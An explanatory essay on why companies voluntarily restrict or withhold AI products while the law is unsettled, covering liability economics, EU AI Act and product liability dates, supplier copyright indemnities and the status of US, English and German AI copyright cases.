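# Why companies restrict AI while the law is unsettled, and what becomes of those restrictions

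## What a hold is and what it waits for

On 10 June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition software. No US federal law required it to stop. In a blog post quoted in Bloomberg News' *Amazon will pause use of facial recognition software by police* (2020), the company said it hoped a year might give Congress enough time to write rules for the technology.

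Companies in many trades have since done something similar with AI. Image libraries and game stores have refused AI-made work, insurers have excluded AI losses from their policies, hospitals have kept AI tools away from patients, and technology firms have launched products in some countries and withheld them from others. A hold is a company's own decision to ban, limit or withhold an AI use that no law yet clearly forbids, tied to an unsettled legal question. The company expects the law to come later. Whether a hold is sensible depends a good deal on who has to settle the question and how long they take.

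Many corporate restrictions are not holds, because the company is obeying a law already in force and has no open question to wait on. Whether a restriction is a hold can depend on its date. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), an EU ban on AI systems that generate sexually explicit content without the consent of the people shown applies from 2 December 2026. A firm that withdrew such a tool from Europe on that day would be following the rule, but withdrawing it two years earlier, because the firm was unsure whether existing privacy law covered it, would have been a hold.

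A company that drops a product because few people buy it is not putting it on hold either. Outsiders can find the difference hard to spot, since blaming "regulatory uncertainty" is more flattering than admitting poor sales. If a court ruled in the company's favour, the company would bring back a product that was on hold, but not one that had sold poorly.

A company that pauses because its technology may be dangerous is not placing a hold. A robotaxi operator that grounds its fleet after a crash, for example, is waiting for its engineers, not for the law. The distinction can be harder to see when a safety pause also raises legal questions, as happened in September 2026 in an argument about whether Anthropic and OpenAI should slow their most advanced work. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who chairs the US president's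 council of science and technology advisers, told the two companies to go ahead and slow down but to stop seeking an antitrust waiver first. Antitrust law might keep the companies from slowing down together, but their reason for doing so would be the technology itself, so the slowdown would not be a hold.

### The parts of a hold

Every hold restricts some use because of an open question. Amazon restricted police use of its facial recognition software because it was unclear what rules would govern that use. The stated trigger is the event the company says it is waiting for, such as a ruling or a statute; Amazon named action by Congress. The scope is whom and what the restriction covers, and Amazon's covered police departments but no other customers. Amazon also made exceptions. Engadget reported that Thorn, Marinus Analytics and the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children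 could keep using the software to find missing children and rescue trafficking victims. The hold had a review date one year away.

The trigger and the review date are separate. Congress had no deadline, and Amazon's post didn't say what would happen if the year ended before Congress acted. A company can also leave out the review date, in which case it has no scheduled point at which it must reconsider the hold. Triggers also vary in precision. An outsider can check whether Congress has passed a law, but deciding "when the law is clearer" is closer to a matter of impression.

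Who a restriction covers depends on the company's place in the supply chain. Amazon restricted its customers, while an employer that bans chatbots from the office restricts its own staff. Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, restricts its suppliers. According to Clyde & Co's *AI generated content in gaming* (2025), Valve may reject a game with AI-made content if the developer cannot prove sufficient rights to the underlying training data.

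### Four kinds of unsettled law

Companies mostly fear liability, a legal duty to pay or otherwise answer for harm or infringement. Their doubts about it come from copyright, negligence and malpractice law, privacy and biometric law, and the new statutes on AI and online platforms.

Copyright law raises questions about both the material used to train an AI system and the material the system produces. Developers train models on copies of existing books, pictures and code, often without asking. In the United States, whether this is legal depends largely on fair use, the defence that allows some copying of protected works without permission. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. The result can vary from case to case, which makes it hard to advise a client in advance.

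The legal problem with AI output is ownership, and countries treat it differently. According to Clyde & Co, the US Copyright Office registers only works with sufficient human authorship, and EU law requires "the author's own intellectual creation". UK law unusually treats the person who made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, though the future of that provision was uncertain when the firm wrote in July 2025. A game studio that uses AI art may therefore have no copyright in it to enforce, and may also infringe someone else's.

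Negligence is harming someone else by failing to take enough care, and malpractice is negligence by a professional, such as a doctor. Courts judge both against the standard of care, which is the level of caution they expect of a reasonable person or firm in the same position. When a tool is new, nobody yet knows what a reasonable person would do with it. A radiologist who follows a wrong AI reading might fall short of the standard. One day, a radiologist who overrides a correct reading or doesn't use the software at all might also fall short.

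Companies shift this risk to one another by contract. An indemnity is a supplier's promise to pay its customer's legal losses from using the product. An exclusion is a clause that removes a named kind of loss from an insurance policy's coverage. A hospital with a solid indemnity from its software supplier can accept legal uncertainty that might deter a hospital whose insurer has just added an exclusion.

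Privacy law governs what a firm may do with information about people, and biometric law covers body measurements that identify them, such as the geometry of a face. The EU adopted its general privacy statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), years before the first popular chatbots, so lawyers have had to use general principles to work out questions such as whether and when a company may train a model on its users' past posts. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes them as still under negotiation. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so companies have to deal with each state's law separately. Illinois, for example, has had a biometric statute since 2008 that lets individuals sue for themselves.

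The new statutes are already written, but it is unclear what they mean, when they will take effect and whether they will be amended. The EU's AI Act bans some AI practices and puts duties on the developers and users of other systems. Its obligations for many "high-risk" systems, those in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out. The EU published that amendment on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. The delay gave firms that had put off preparing another sixteen months, and it meant that firms that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to. Platform statutes such as the EU's Digital Services Act raise similar doubts whenever a company builds AI into a service they already cover.

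### Who settles the question, and how long it takes

Copyright and negligence questions go mainly to courts. A regulator usually handles privacy questions first, at least in Europe, and the courts then review what it did. The legislature writes the new statutes, and an agency then works out what they mean in practice.

US courts are slow to bring civil cases to trial. In the year to 30 June 2026, the median federal civil case that reached trial took 33.7 months to get there, according to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). The median for all civil cases, from filing to the end, was 6.9 months, but many lawsuits settle or end on a procedural point, so a company waiting for a court to resolve a legal question may not get an answer when a case ends.

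An appeal adds a median of 5.8 to 15.9 months, depending on the region, according to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* (2026). The slowest appeals court covers New York, where authors and newspapers have sued OpenAI, and the median wait for a civil trial in Manhattan's federal district is 38.4 months. Together, these come to about four and a half years, though this is a rough figure because the medians describe different sets of cases. The appeals court's ruling then binds only the trial courts in its region. The Supreme Court could settle the question for the whole country, but it decided only 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, and appeals court rulings are often final, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026).

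One copyright case shows how slowly courts can settle these questions. In 2020, Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used summaries from the Westlaw legal database to train a rival search tool. The trial judge ruled on fair use on 11 February 2025 (Authors Alliance, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026), and the appeal court upheld him on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. That decision took six years, and the lawsuit is still not over, because the appeal was interlocutory, meaning it came before the trial court had finished.

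A court ruling can also leave room for argument. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's tool was not generative; it only returned passages from existing judicial opinions. A company that makes or sells AI pictures cannot tell from that alone where it stands. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writing for a group that represents copyright owners, thinks the reasoning carries over to generative AI. Authors Alliance think the court got the law wrong. A hold set to end on "a court ruling" could have ended that day or continued, depending on which commentary the company's lawyers accepted.

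Negligence is worse in this respect, because US negligence law is mostly state law. Fifty sets of courts build up the standard of care case by case, and no single judgment settles it for the country. In Europe, national courts can refer a question of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg and pause their own case while they wait. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026) puts the average length of its proceedings at 16.7 months, down from 17.7 the year before.

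The time legislatures take to pass a law varies widely. The Commission proposed a new product liability directive on 28 September 2022 (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, 2022). The EU institutions signed it 25 months later, on 23 October 2024, and gave the member states another 25 months, until 9 December 2026, to write it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*, 2024). The AI Omnibus, which mostly gave companies more time, went from proposal to signature in under eight months.

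Some awaited laws never come. The Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022, then withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded it back, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. A company that had tied a hold to that directive would still be waiting. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported the same month that US senators from both parties were proposing civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models.

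Agencies can move faster than courts because they can publish guidance without waiting for a lawsuit, but they can also hold back on enforcement. Under the AI Act, providers of the most advanced models have had duties since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. It can now demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce risks, fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or have the model taken off the market. Even so, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (European Commission, 2026) calls technical talks with providers the Commission's "first tool of choice".

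### The dates now in play

The AI Act's transparency duties also took effect in August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), chatbot providers must tell users that they are dealing with a machine, deepfakes need labels, and companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that providers of generative systems on the market before August got a few more months to add machine-readable marks to their output.

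| Date | What applies in the EU | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement against providers of general-purpose AI models; transparency duties | European Commission |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content; marking duty for older generative systems | European Commission, AKOS |
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for national product liability laws that cover software | EU Monitor |
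| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI systems in listed areas of use | Orrick |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | European Commission |

The December 2026 product liability rules probably matter most to a company that worries about physical harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes strict liability, which means an injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless, as a negligence claim would require. The directive counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

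The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company may rebut these presumptions, but it cannot use its terms of service to limit its liability to the injured person, because the directive forbids such clauses.

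But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. The maker of a health app will therefore learn a good deal on 9 December, but an image library with questions about training data will learn nothing, because copyright infringement is not covered.

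Even the app maker will not learn everything, because a directive binds governments and generally reaches companies only through national law. The law firm Covington (2025), in a survey updated in August 2026, found that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws and that eight other countries had published bills. These texts already differ, since most keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the science of the time and Finland's draft does not. Faegre Drinker report that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. According to the consultant Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

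## How unclear liability leads a firm to stop

A company that cannot tell what it would be liable for may add precautions or keep its product off the market until a court or legislature settles the question. Economists have a theory for each response. Both theories assume the company cares only about expected profit, so neither depends on it being averse to risk.

### Too much care, or too little

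Negligence standards use words like "reasonable", and a company learns what they mean when a judge or jury applies them to something it has already done. It therefore can't be sure of avoiding liability by meeting the standard exactly, as a company in a textbook case can. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984) works out how this uncertainty affects a company's choices, and *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) does so more formally.

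One of their examples is a railway. It can save money by spending less on spark arresters, but then its engines set more fires in the neighbouring fields. Call the level of risk x. The railway's benefit from that risk is B(x), the expected harm to its neighbours is L(x), and F(x) is the chance that a court will find the risk too high and make the railway pay for all the harm. Its expected profit is then

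p(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x)

Uncertainty about liability distorts the railway's choice in two opposite ways. The railway may escape liability for a fire, so it gains only part of the benefit of preventing one. With a 50% chance of liability, preventing $1m of harm saves the railway $500,000 on average, which encourages too little care. But extra care also makes the railway less likely to have to pay for the fires that still happen, which encourages too much care.

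To see which effect wins, take the level of risk that is best for society, x*, where a little more risk would earn the railway exactly what it cost the neighbours. At that point the railway's gain from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

The prime marks stand for rates of change. The part before the minus sign is the extra harm that the railway expects not to pay for, and the part after it is the increased chance of paying for everything. If the result is negative, the railway over-complies, taking more precaution than the law requires because the legal line is unclear, and if it is positive, the railway under-complies.

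In a hypothetical case, an AI company's image generator causes $10m of expected harm, and half of all judges would find its content filter inadequate. A better filter costs $600,000 but prevents only $200,000 of harm, so it is a waste of money for society. But if judges mostly agree with one another, a small improvement may satisfy many of the doubters and cut the chance of liability from 50% to 40%. The company's expected liability then falls from $5m to $3.92m. It buys the filter because that saving is larger than the filter's price.

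Now suppose that judges disagree widely, so any one improvement persuades very few of them. A different filter, also costing $600,000, would prevent $1m of harm but cut the chance of liability only from 50% to 49%. The company's expected bill would fall from $5m to $4.41m. That saving of $590,000 is slightly less than the filter costs, so the company doesn't buy it, even though society would benefit if it did.

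A little uncertainty therefore tends to produce too much care, and a lot can produce too little. If harm rises in proportion to risk and the standards that courts might apply form a bell curve around x*, the formula switches from too much care to too little only when the curve's standard deviation reaches about 80% of x*. Calfee and Craswell show that over-compliance is likely even when courts err equally often towards strictness and leniency, unless the best level of risk is close to zero. *Legal Error*, Schwartz's (1998) survey of this literature, likewise concludes that excessive care prevails unless decision-makers' views vary a great deal.

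Grady and Kahan object that this depends on how courts calculate damages. Kahan's example, as Schwartz retells it, is a fence that protects passers-by from cricket balls. Ten feet is the right height, but the courts wrongly demand eleven. If the owner of a ten-foot fence pays only for injuries that an eleventh foot would have prevented, the owner will leave the fence as it is, because paying for those few injuries costs less than adding the foot. Under this rule, legal error never produces too much care. Calfee and Craswell reach the same result when they assume a company pays only for the harm above the permitted level.

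Schwartz finds Grady and Kahan persuasive in principle but doubts that courts can always follow their rule. Courts can easily tell which balls would have cleared an eleven-foot fence, but they have much more trouble telling which accidents a speeding driver would have had anyway. They often ignore that question and hold the driver liable for every accident.

Gibson (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, wrote that awards for copyright infringement often far exceed the price of a licence, and that a court order can halt a project before the defendant has had a chance to prove fair use. A company that goes slightly beyond what copyright law allows may therefore lose much more than it gained by doing so. In Calfee and Craswell's model, large penalties for slight violations lead companies to over-comply, so copyright law probably causes a good deal of over-compliance.

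Dislike of risk and the cost of suing also make companies more cautious. Calfee and Craswell show in an appendix that a risk-averse company will pay extra to reduce its chance of liability. Schwartz adds that because lawsuits cost money to bring, a company that lowers a claimant's chance of winning may deter the claim altogether.

None of this fully explains why a company would stop. The railway adjusts its precautions by degrees, but a company that imposes a hold often has no product left to make safer. Some economists model compliance as a yes-or-no choice and find that legal error only weakens the incentive to comply, because a company that obeys the rules may still lose in court. Withdrawal avoids that risk, since a judge may find an image generator's filter inadequate however good it is, but a company that never released the generator has caused no harm for anyone to sue over. Withdrawal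 is most attractive when no affordable precaution would greatly reduce the risk of liability.

### Launch now, or wait for the ruling

The economics of irreversible investment explains better than over-compliance why a company would shelve a product that it expects to be profitable even after damages. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, studied why firms put off building when the outlook becomes uncertain, even if the projects look profitable. A firm that waits can still build later, but once it has built, it cannot undo the decision when bad news arrives. It should therefore go ahead only if it would lose more by delaying than the chance of discovering a mistake multiplied by the size of that mistake. The 1983 journal version describes the choice as trading the extra returns from early commitment against the information gained by waiting. Dixit and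 Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), apply this kind of reasoning to hiring and new products as well as equipment.

A company cannot fully undo the launch of an AI feature. Even if it switches the feature off on the day of a bad ruling, it still owes damages for the period when the feature was on.

Suppose a feature would earn a company $4m a year in profit. A court will decide in two years whether the feature is lawful. If it is, eight more years of profit will follow. There is a 30% chance that the court will find it unlawful, in which case a company that has already launched it must withdraw it and pay $50m. This example ignores interest.

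If the company launches now, it earns $8m before the ruling. It then has a 70% chance of earning another $32m, which is worth $22.4m on average, and a 30% chance of a $50m bill, which costs it $15m on average. Launching is therefore worth 8 + 22.4 − 15 = $15.4m. If the company waits, it gives up the first $8m but avoids the $15m average cost, which leaves $22.4m. Launching would be profitable, but waiting is worth $7m more, so the company waits. This $7m is the value of waiting, which is what the company gains by deciding after the uncertainty is resolved instead of before.

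The company collects the $22.4m after a favourable ruling whether or not it launched early, so that sum cancels out of the comparison. That leaves $8m of early profit against a 30% chance of losing $50m, and launching early breaks even only if that chance is 16% (8/50). Even an enormous market after the ruling is therefore no reason to launch before it. In Bernanke's more general model, too, the decision depends on how bad the bad news might be, and making the good news better doesn't change it.

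| Assumption changed | Launch now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15.4m | $22.4m | Wait |
| Profits after the ruling are ten times larger | $217m | $224m | Wait |
| Waiting loses a quarter of later profits to rivals | $15.4m | $16.8m | Wait, narrowly |
| A supplier's indemnity covers 80% of damages | $27.4m | $22.4m | Launch |

In this example, launching carries an expected loss only when the chance of an unfavourable ruling exceeds about 49%. Between 16% and 49%, the company holds back a product on which it expects to make a profit. This follows from the arithmetic alone, though an outsider might mistake it for excessive caution or a moral objection.

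Later profits no longer cancel out of the comparison if the company loses market share while it waits. If rivals take a quarter of those profits, waiting is worth $16.8m, only $1.4m more than launching, and the break-even chance rises from 16% to about 28%. If rivals took just under a third, the company would do better to launch. This may be why a firm with a secure market can wait longer than one with close competitors, even if their lawyers agree about the law.

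The length of the wait can also matter, depending on whether damages grow with use. Suppose the ruling takes four and a half years, roughly the combined median for a trial and an appeal in New York. If damages stay at $50m however long the feature runs, the company should launch, because waiting costs $18m in early profit, more than the $15m expected loss. If damages instead grow by $25m for every year of use, they rise in proportion to the early profit, and the break-even chance stays at 16% whether the court takes two years or ten.

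A company gains nothing by waiting for a ruling that is not coming. Bernanke points out that uncertainty does not affect the decision to invest if nobody expects it to be resolved soon. A company still waiting for the EU's withdrawn AI liability directive cannot use the value of waiting to justify holding off on AI unless it thinks Parliament will get the directive revived. It might have other reasons for caution, but they would have to justify holding off without any promise of an answer.

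Interest makes little difference. At 10% a year, the break-even chance rises from 16% to about 17%.

The company may also be able to buy a licence from everyone who might sue. It could then collect all ten years of profit, $40m, whatever the court decided, so it should be willing to pay up to $17.6m for the licence instead of waiting. Gibson describes a documentary-maker who has filmed a man singing two lines of a Bruce Springsteen song while holding a *Newsweek* cover in front of the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame. She may well have a good fair use defence for all three. But Gibson argues that even someone indifferent to risk would ask permission, because a small chance of a severe penalty has a higher expected cost than the licence. An AI developer with millions of works in its training data would find it much harder to identify and pay everyone with a possible claim.

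### When the supplier promises to pay

Most companies that use generative AI buy it from someone else, and the large suppliers now offer to take on part of the copyright risk. In 2023, Adobe promised to indemnify business users of its Firefly image generator. According to the law firm Proskauer's article *OpenAI's Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI-Created Content*, Microsoft, IBM, Google and OpenAI made their own offers that year, though OpenAI's excluded users of the free ChatGPT and ChatGPT Plus.

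An indemnity can reverse the decision to wait. If the supplier pays 80% of the damages in the example, the company's bill falls from $50m to $10m and its expected loss from $15m to $3m. Launching is then worth $27.4m. Cover for 47% of the damages would be enough to make launching the better choice.

But that assumes the supplier will actually pay. OpenAI's *Service terms*, in the version of 13 November 2026, promise cover to customers of its API, which lets them build OpenAI's models into their own software, and to organisations on the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare versions of ChatGPT. The indemnity covers claims that the customer's use or distribution of the output infringes someone's intellectual property. OpenAI will not pay if the customer:

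- knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe;
- disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant filters, citations or safety features;
- modified the output, or combined it with products from elsewhere;
- had no right to use the material it put in;
- faces a trademark claim over its use of the output in trade;
- got the infringing output from a third party's offering.

OpenAI also gives no indemnity for beta services or for Prompt-to-Voice, its tool for making synthetic voices from written descriptions.

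Substantive editing is one way to supply the human authorship that US copyright requires, according to Debevoise's *Practical Considerations for Managing IP Risk in AI-Generated Content* (2026). But because OpenAI's protection excludes modified output, a game studio that reworks a generated picture enough to own the result may lose that protection if someone sues over it. If the studio leaves the picture unedited, it keeps the protection, but competitors may be free to copy the picture.

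Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment is more lenient on this point. *For Online Services*, the relevant part of Microsoft's product terms as of June 2026, rules out only modifications that the customer knows, or should know, are likely to infringe. The customer must also leave the safety systems alone and have sufficient rights to its input, and the commitment again excludes trademark claims. If a product has adjustable safety systems, the customer must put in place every safeguard on a separate list.

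That list is demanding. In a version with entries dated up to May 2024, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* required customers building on its Azure OpenAI service to instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test their product for copied material, deal with any significant copying they found, and keep a report to show Microsoft if someone sued. Text and code generators also needed filters for protected material and for attempts to get round the model's restrictions. A customer asking Microsoft to defend it had to prove it had done all this.

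Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (to 15 November 2026) records a "clarification" on 1 August of which products the commitment covers. According to *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, customers of products with configurable safety systems must now follow the published safeguards even if they never change the default settings. A small company that switched on such a product and assumed it was covered might be wrong.

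Conditions like these can undo the effect of the promise. Suppose the company in the example thinks there is a 50% chance that its 80% indemnity will hold up. On average the indemnity then covers 40% of the damages, launching is worth $21.4m, and the company goes back to waiting. Whether the company can meet the conditions and prove it with records matters more than the percentage promised.

An output indemnity may also not cover the claim the customer is worried about. Debevoise warns that a company using someone else's model could face claims over how the developer trained it, and advises customers to check whether their supplier covers those claims. It cites a September 2025 ruling, unrelated to AI, in which a US appeals court restored a verdict against Disney over a contractor's use of infringing visual-effects software on *Beauty and the Beast*. Courts can hold a company responsible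 for someone else's infringement if the company benefited from the infringement and was able to control it.

Microsoft's terms require customers to indemnify Microsoft, with no cap, for claims arising from uses in which a failure of the service could kill or seriously injure someone. OpenAI says in its terms that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A copyright indemnity may help persuade a publisher or a game studio to use AI, but it would do little to reassure a hospital worried about malpractice.

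An indemnity could persuade a company to stop waiting, but it is unclear how often one has. When Microsoft extended its commitment to Azure OpenAI, it said it aimed to address customers' concerns about infringement liability. Microsoft evidently thought that liability was putting customers off, but this doesn't show what those customers did next. A before-and-after comparison wouldn't settle the question either, because the main suppliers made their offers at about the same time and their models were improving quickly.

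### What the sums leave out

The example assumes that the company weighs gains against losses as a single person would. In a real company, the legal department may make the final decision, and colleagues are more likely to remember the lawyer who approved a product that lost $50m than the one who turned down $8m of profit. A lawyer who is held responsible only for losses has reason to refuse even at a 1% chance of liability, when the expected loss is $500,000. Such a company will hold back far more products than the 16% break-even suggests.

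Other firms can force a company to be cautious. Gibson notes that film producers and publishers have to satisfy conservative insurers and distributors, who may insist on a licence the producer thinks unnecessary. If an AI company's insurer starts excluding AI claims, the company has to bear the whole $50m itself, even if its own view of the law hasn't changed.

The $50m excludes damage to the company's reputation, which can come from launching or from staying out. A company that depends on artists or authors may lose them if it launches, whatever the court eventually decides, while one that has promised investors an AI product may suffer if it stays out.

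Small companies may also have less to lose. A start-up with only $10m can lose only that much to a $50m judgment, which for its owners works like an 80% indemnity. They would therefore launch in cases where a large company would wait. The people harmed might never collect the other $40m, so the start-up's willingness to launch doesn't show that its product is any safer or more lawful.

A company can also try to get the question settled sooner. In the example, an immediate ruling would give the company a 70% chance of all ten years' profit, worth $28m, compared with $22.4m if it has to wait two years. It might even prefer a fairly burdensome rule to none. If a new law clearly allowed the feature but compliance costs took 40% of the profit, the company would keep $24m, still more than waiting is worth.

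That fits how large corporations behave, according to *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (Baker and Raskolnikov, 2017). They lobby agencies to clarify vague standards, and will accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. In Baker and Raskolnikov's model, greater legal uncertainty hurts companies when worse violations bring heavier penalties or a greater chance of enforcement. But they find that companies that act only with advance approval from a cautious regulator can gain from uncertainty. A company's attitude to unclear law may therefore depend on whether it needs approval before acting.

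Finally, the example treats the 30% chance as fixed, but companies may be able to change it. Judges and legislators may hesitate to ban a service that millions of people already use. If launching early lowered the chance of an unfavourable ruling from 30% to 21%, the company in the example would do slightly better to launch. Caution can push the law the other way. When companies buy licences to be safe, courts can treat those licences as evidence that the companies needed them, which Gibson calls doctrinal feedback.

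The date of the ruling isn't fixed either. Courts decide disputes that people bring to them, so if every company waited for a ruling on AI training, there might be no case to rule on. The Ross ruling exists because Ross Intelligence went ahead and Thomson Reuters sued. A company that waits is usually relying on a bolder one to launch, get sued and pay the legal costs.

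## Image libraries, game stores and publishers that refused AI content over copyright

Some companies launched before the law was settled, and copyright owners sued them. By December 2026, judges in the United States, England and Germany had issued conflicting rulings on how copyright applies to AI models. Meanwhile, image libraries, game stores and publishers had been refusing AI-made content, some since 2022, and several gave unsettled copyright law as a reason.

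These refusals stem from the two copyright questions about training and output. The question about output covers both who owns a generated picture and who is liable if it infringes.

An image generator can be trained unlawfully and still produce pictures that don't infringe copyright. Suppose a studio uses such a generator to make a game's artwork. The developer of the generator owes damages for the copying done in training. But under US law the artwork infringes only if it is substantially similar to a protected picture, and most generated pictures aren't that close to any single one. A store that sells the game is therefore in much less danger than the developer. It still runs some risk, because if a picture does copy a protected one, the store is liable for selling it even if it had no way of knowing.

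### How the cases stand

| Case | Main outcome | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (US) | Training a rival search tool was not fair use; appeal court agreed, 29 September 2026 | Rest of the case unfinished |
| Bartz v. Anthropic (US) | Training was fair use, keeping pirated books was not, June 2025 | $1.5bn settlement approved 20 July 2026; separate suits continue |
| Kadrey v. Meta (US) | Training on thirteen authors' books was fair use, 25 June 2025 | Still open, with related suits before the same judge |
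| In re OpenAI (US) | No fair use ruling by early November 2026 | Both sides have argued for and against a decision without trial |
| Getty v. Stability AI (England) | Model is not an infringing copy, 4 November 2025 | Getty appealed |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Germany) | Model and output infringed song lyrics, 11 November 2025 | OpenAI said it would appeal |
| GEMA v. Suno (Germany) | Training, model and output all infringed, July 2026 | Court ordered damages |

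According to Montgomery-Reeves's appeal ruling against Ross, the company hired a contractor that wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The drafters based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, the summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters' editors attach to each opinion. Ross then trained its search engine on the memos. The trial judge found that the drafters had copied 2,243 headnotes so plainly that no reasonable juror could think otherwise.

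Ross advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. This counted heavily against Ross in the appeal court, which held that it had used the headnotes for a purpose highly similar to Westlaw's, as an aspiring direct competitor.

Authors Alliance objects most strongly to the finding, earlier in the ruling, that copyright protects the headnotes at all. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea, and there may be only a few ways to state a court's holding in one line. This objection would be of little help to the developer of an image generator, since there are countless ways to paint a castle. The court's reasoning about competition could matter much more to that developer. Copyright lawyers expect parties in the pending AI cases to test that reasoning almost immediately,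 according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

Two trial judges in California had already sided with generative AI developers on training in June 2025, within days of each other. One of them, Judge William Alsup, ruled that training Anthropic's chatbot Claude on books was fair use. But he also found that Anthropic had infringed authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), Anthropic faced a trial in December 2025 on how much it owed, with potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and settled for $1.5bn.

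The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). US law ordinarily lets the owner of a registered copyright claim at least $750 for each work infringed, or about $360m for all the books, so Anthropic paid roughly four times the minimum.

Anthropic settled over how it had acquired and kept its copies of the books, after winning on the training itself. Under Judge Alsup's reasoning, a developer that bought every book would have a good argument that it owed nothing for training on them. The plaintiffs never alleged that Claude had given its users infringing copies, so the case is little help to a company worried about selling AI output.

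Anthropic's deputy general counsel said after the settlement's approval that Alsup's ruling on training "remains the law today". The ruling came from one trial judge, so other courts can decline to follow it, and the settlement means no appeal court will review it in that case. Authors and publishers who opted out are still suing Anthropic separately.

In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria looked more closely at the market for books. He found Meta's use of the books highly transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from the originals, and said the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that they had no evidence of such harm, and Meta won.

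Chhabria nevertheless thought that other authors might win with better evidence. His theory, known as market dilution, is that a model can flood the market with competing books and so reduce human authors' sales, even if none of the new books copies an old one. Alsup had rejected much the same argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books.

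If Chhabria is right about market dilution, the lawfulness of training may depend partly on how many AI-made works reach buyers and how they affect prices. Stores that accept such works would then add to the evidence against the developers whose tools made them.

The thirteen authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, noting that judges had already disagreed on the question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. The case was still open on 28 October 2026, when he took over three later suits by other authors against Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026).

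The next important American ruling may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a group of suits against OpenAI in which publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that in early November the publishers were waiting for him to rule on summary judgment, which decides a question without a trial. OpenAI had quoted 20 outside briefs in its support, including one from the US government, and several argued against market dilution.

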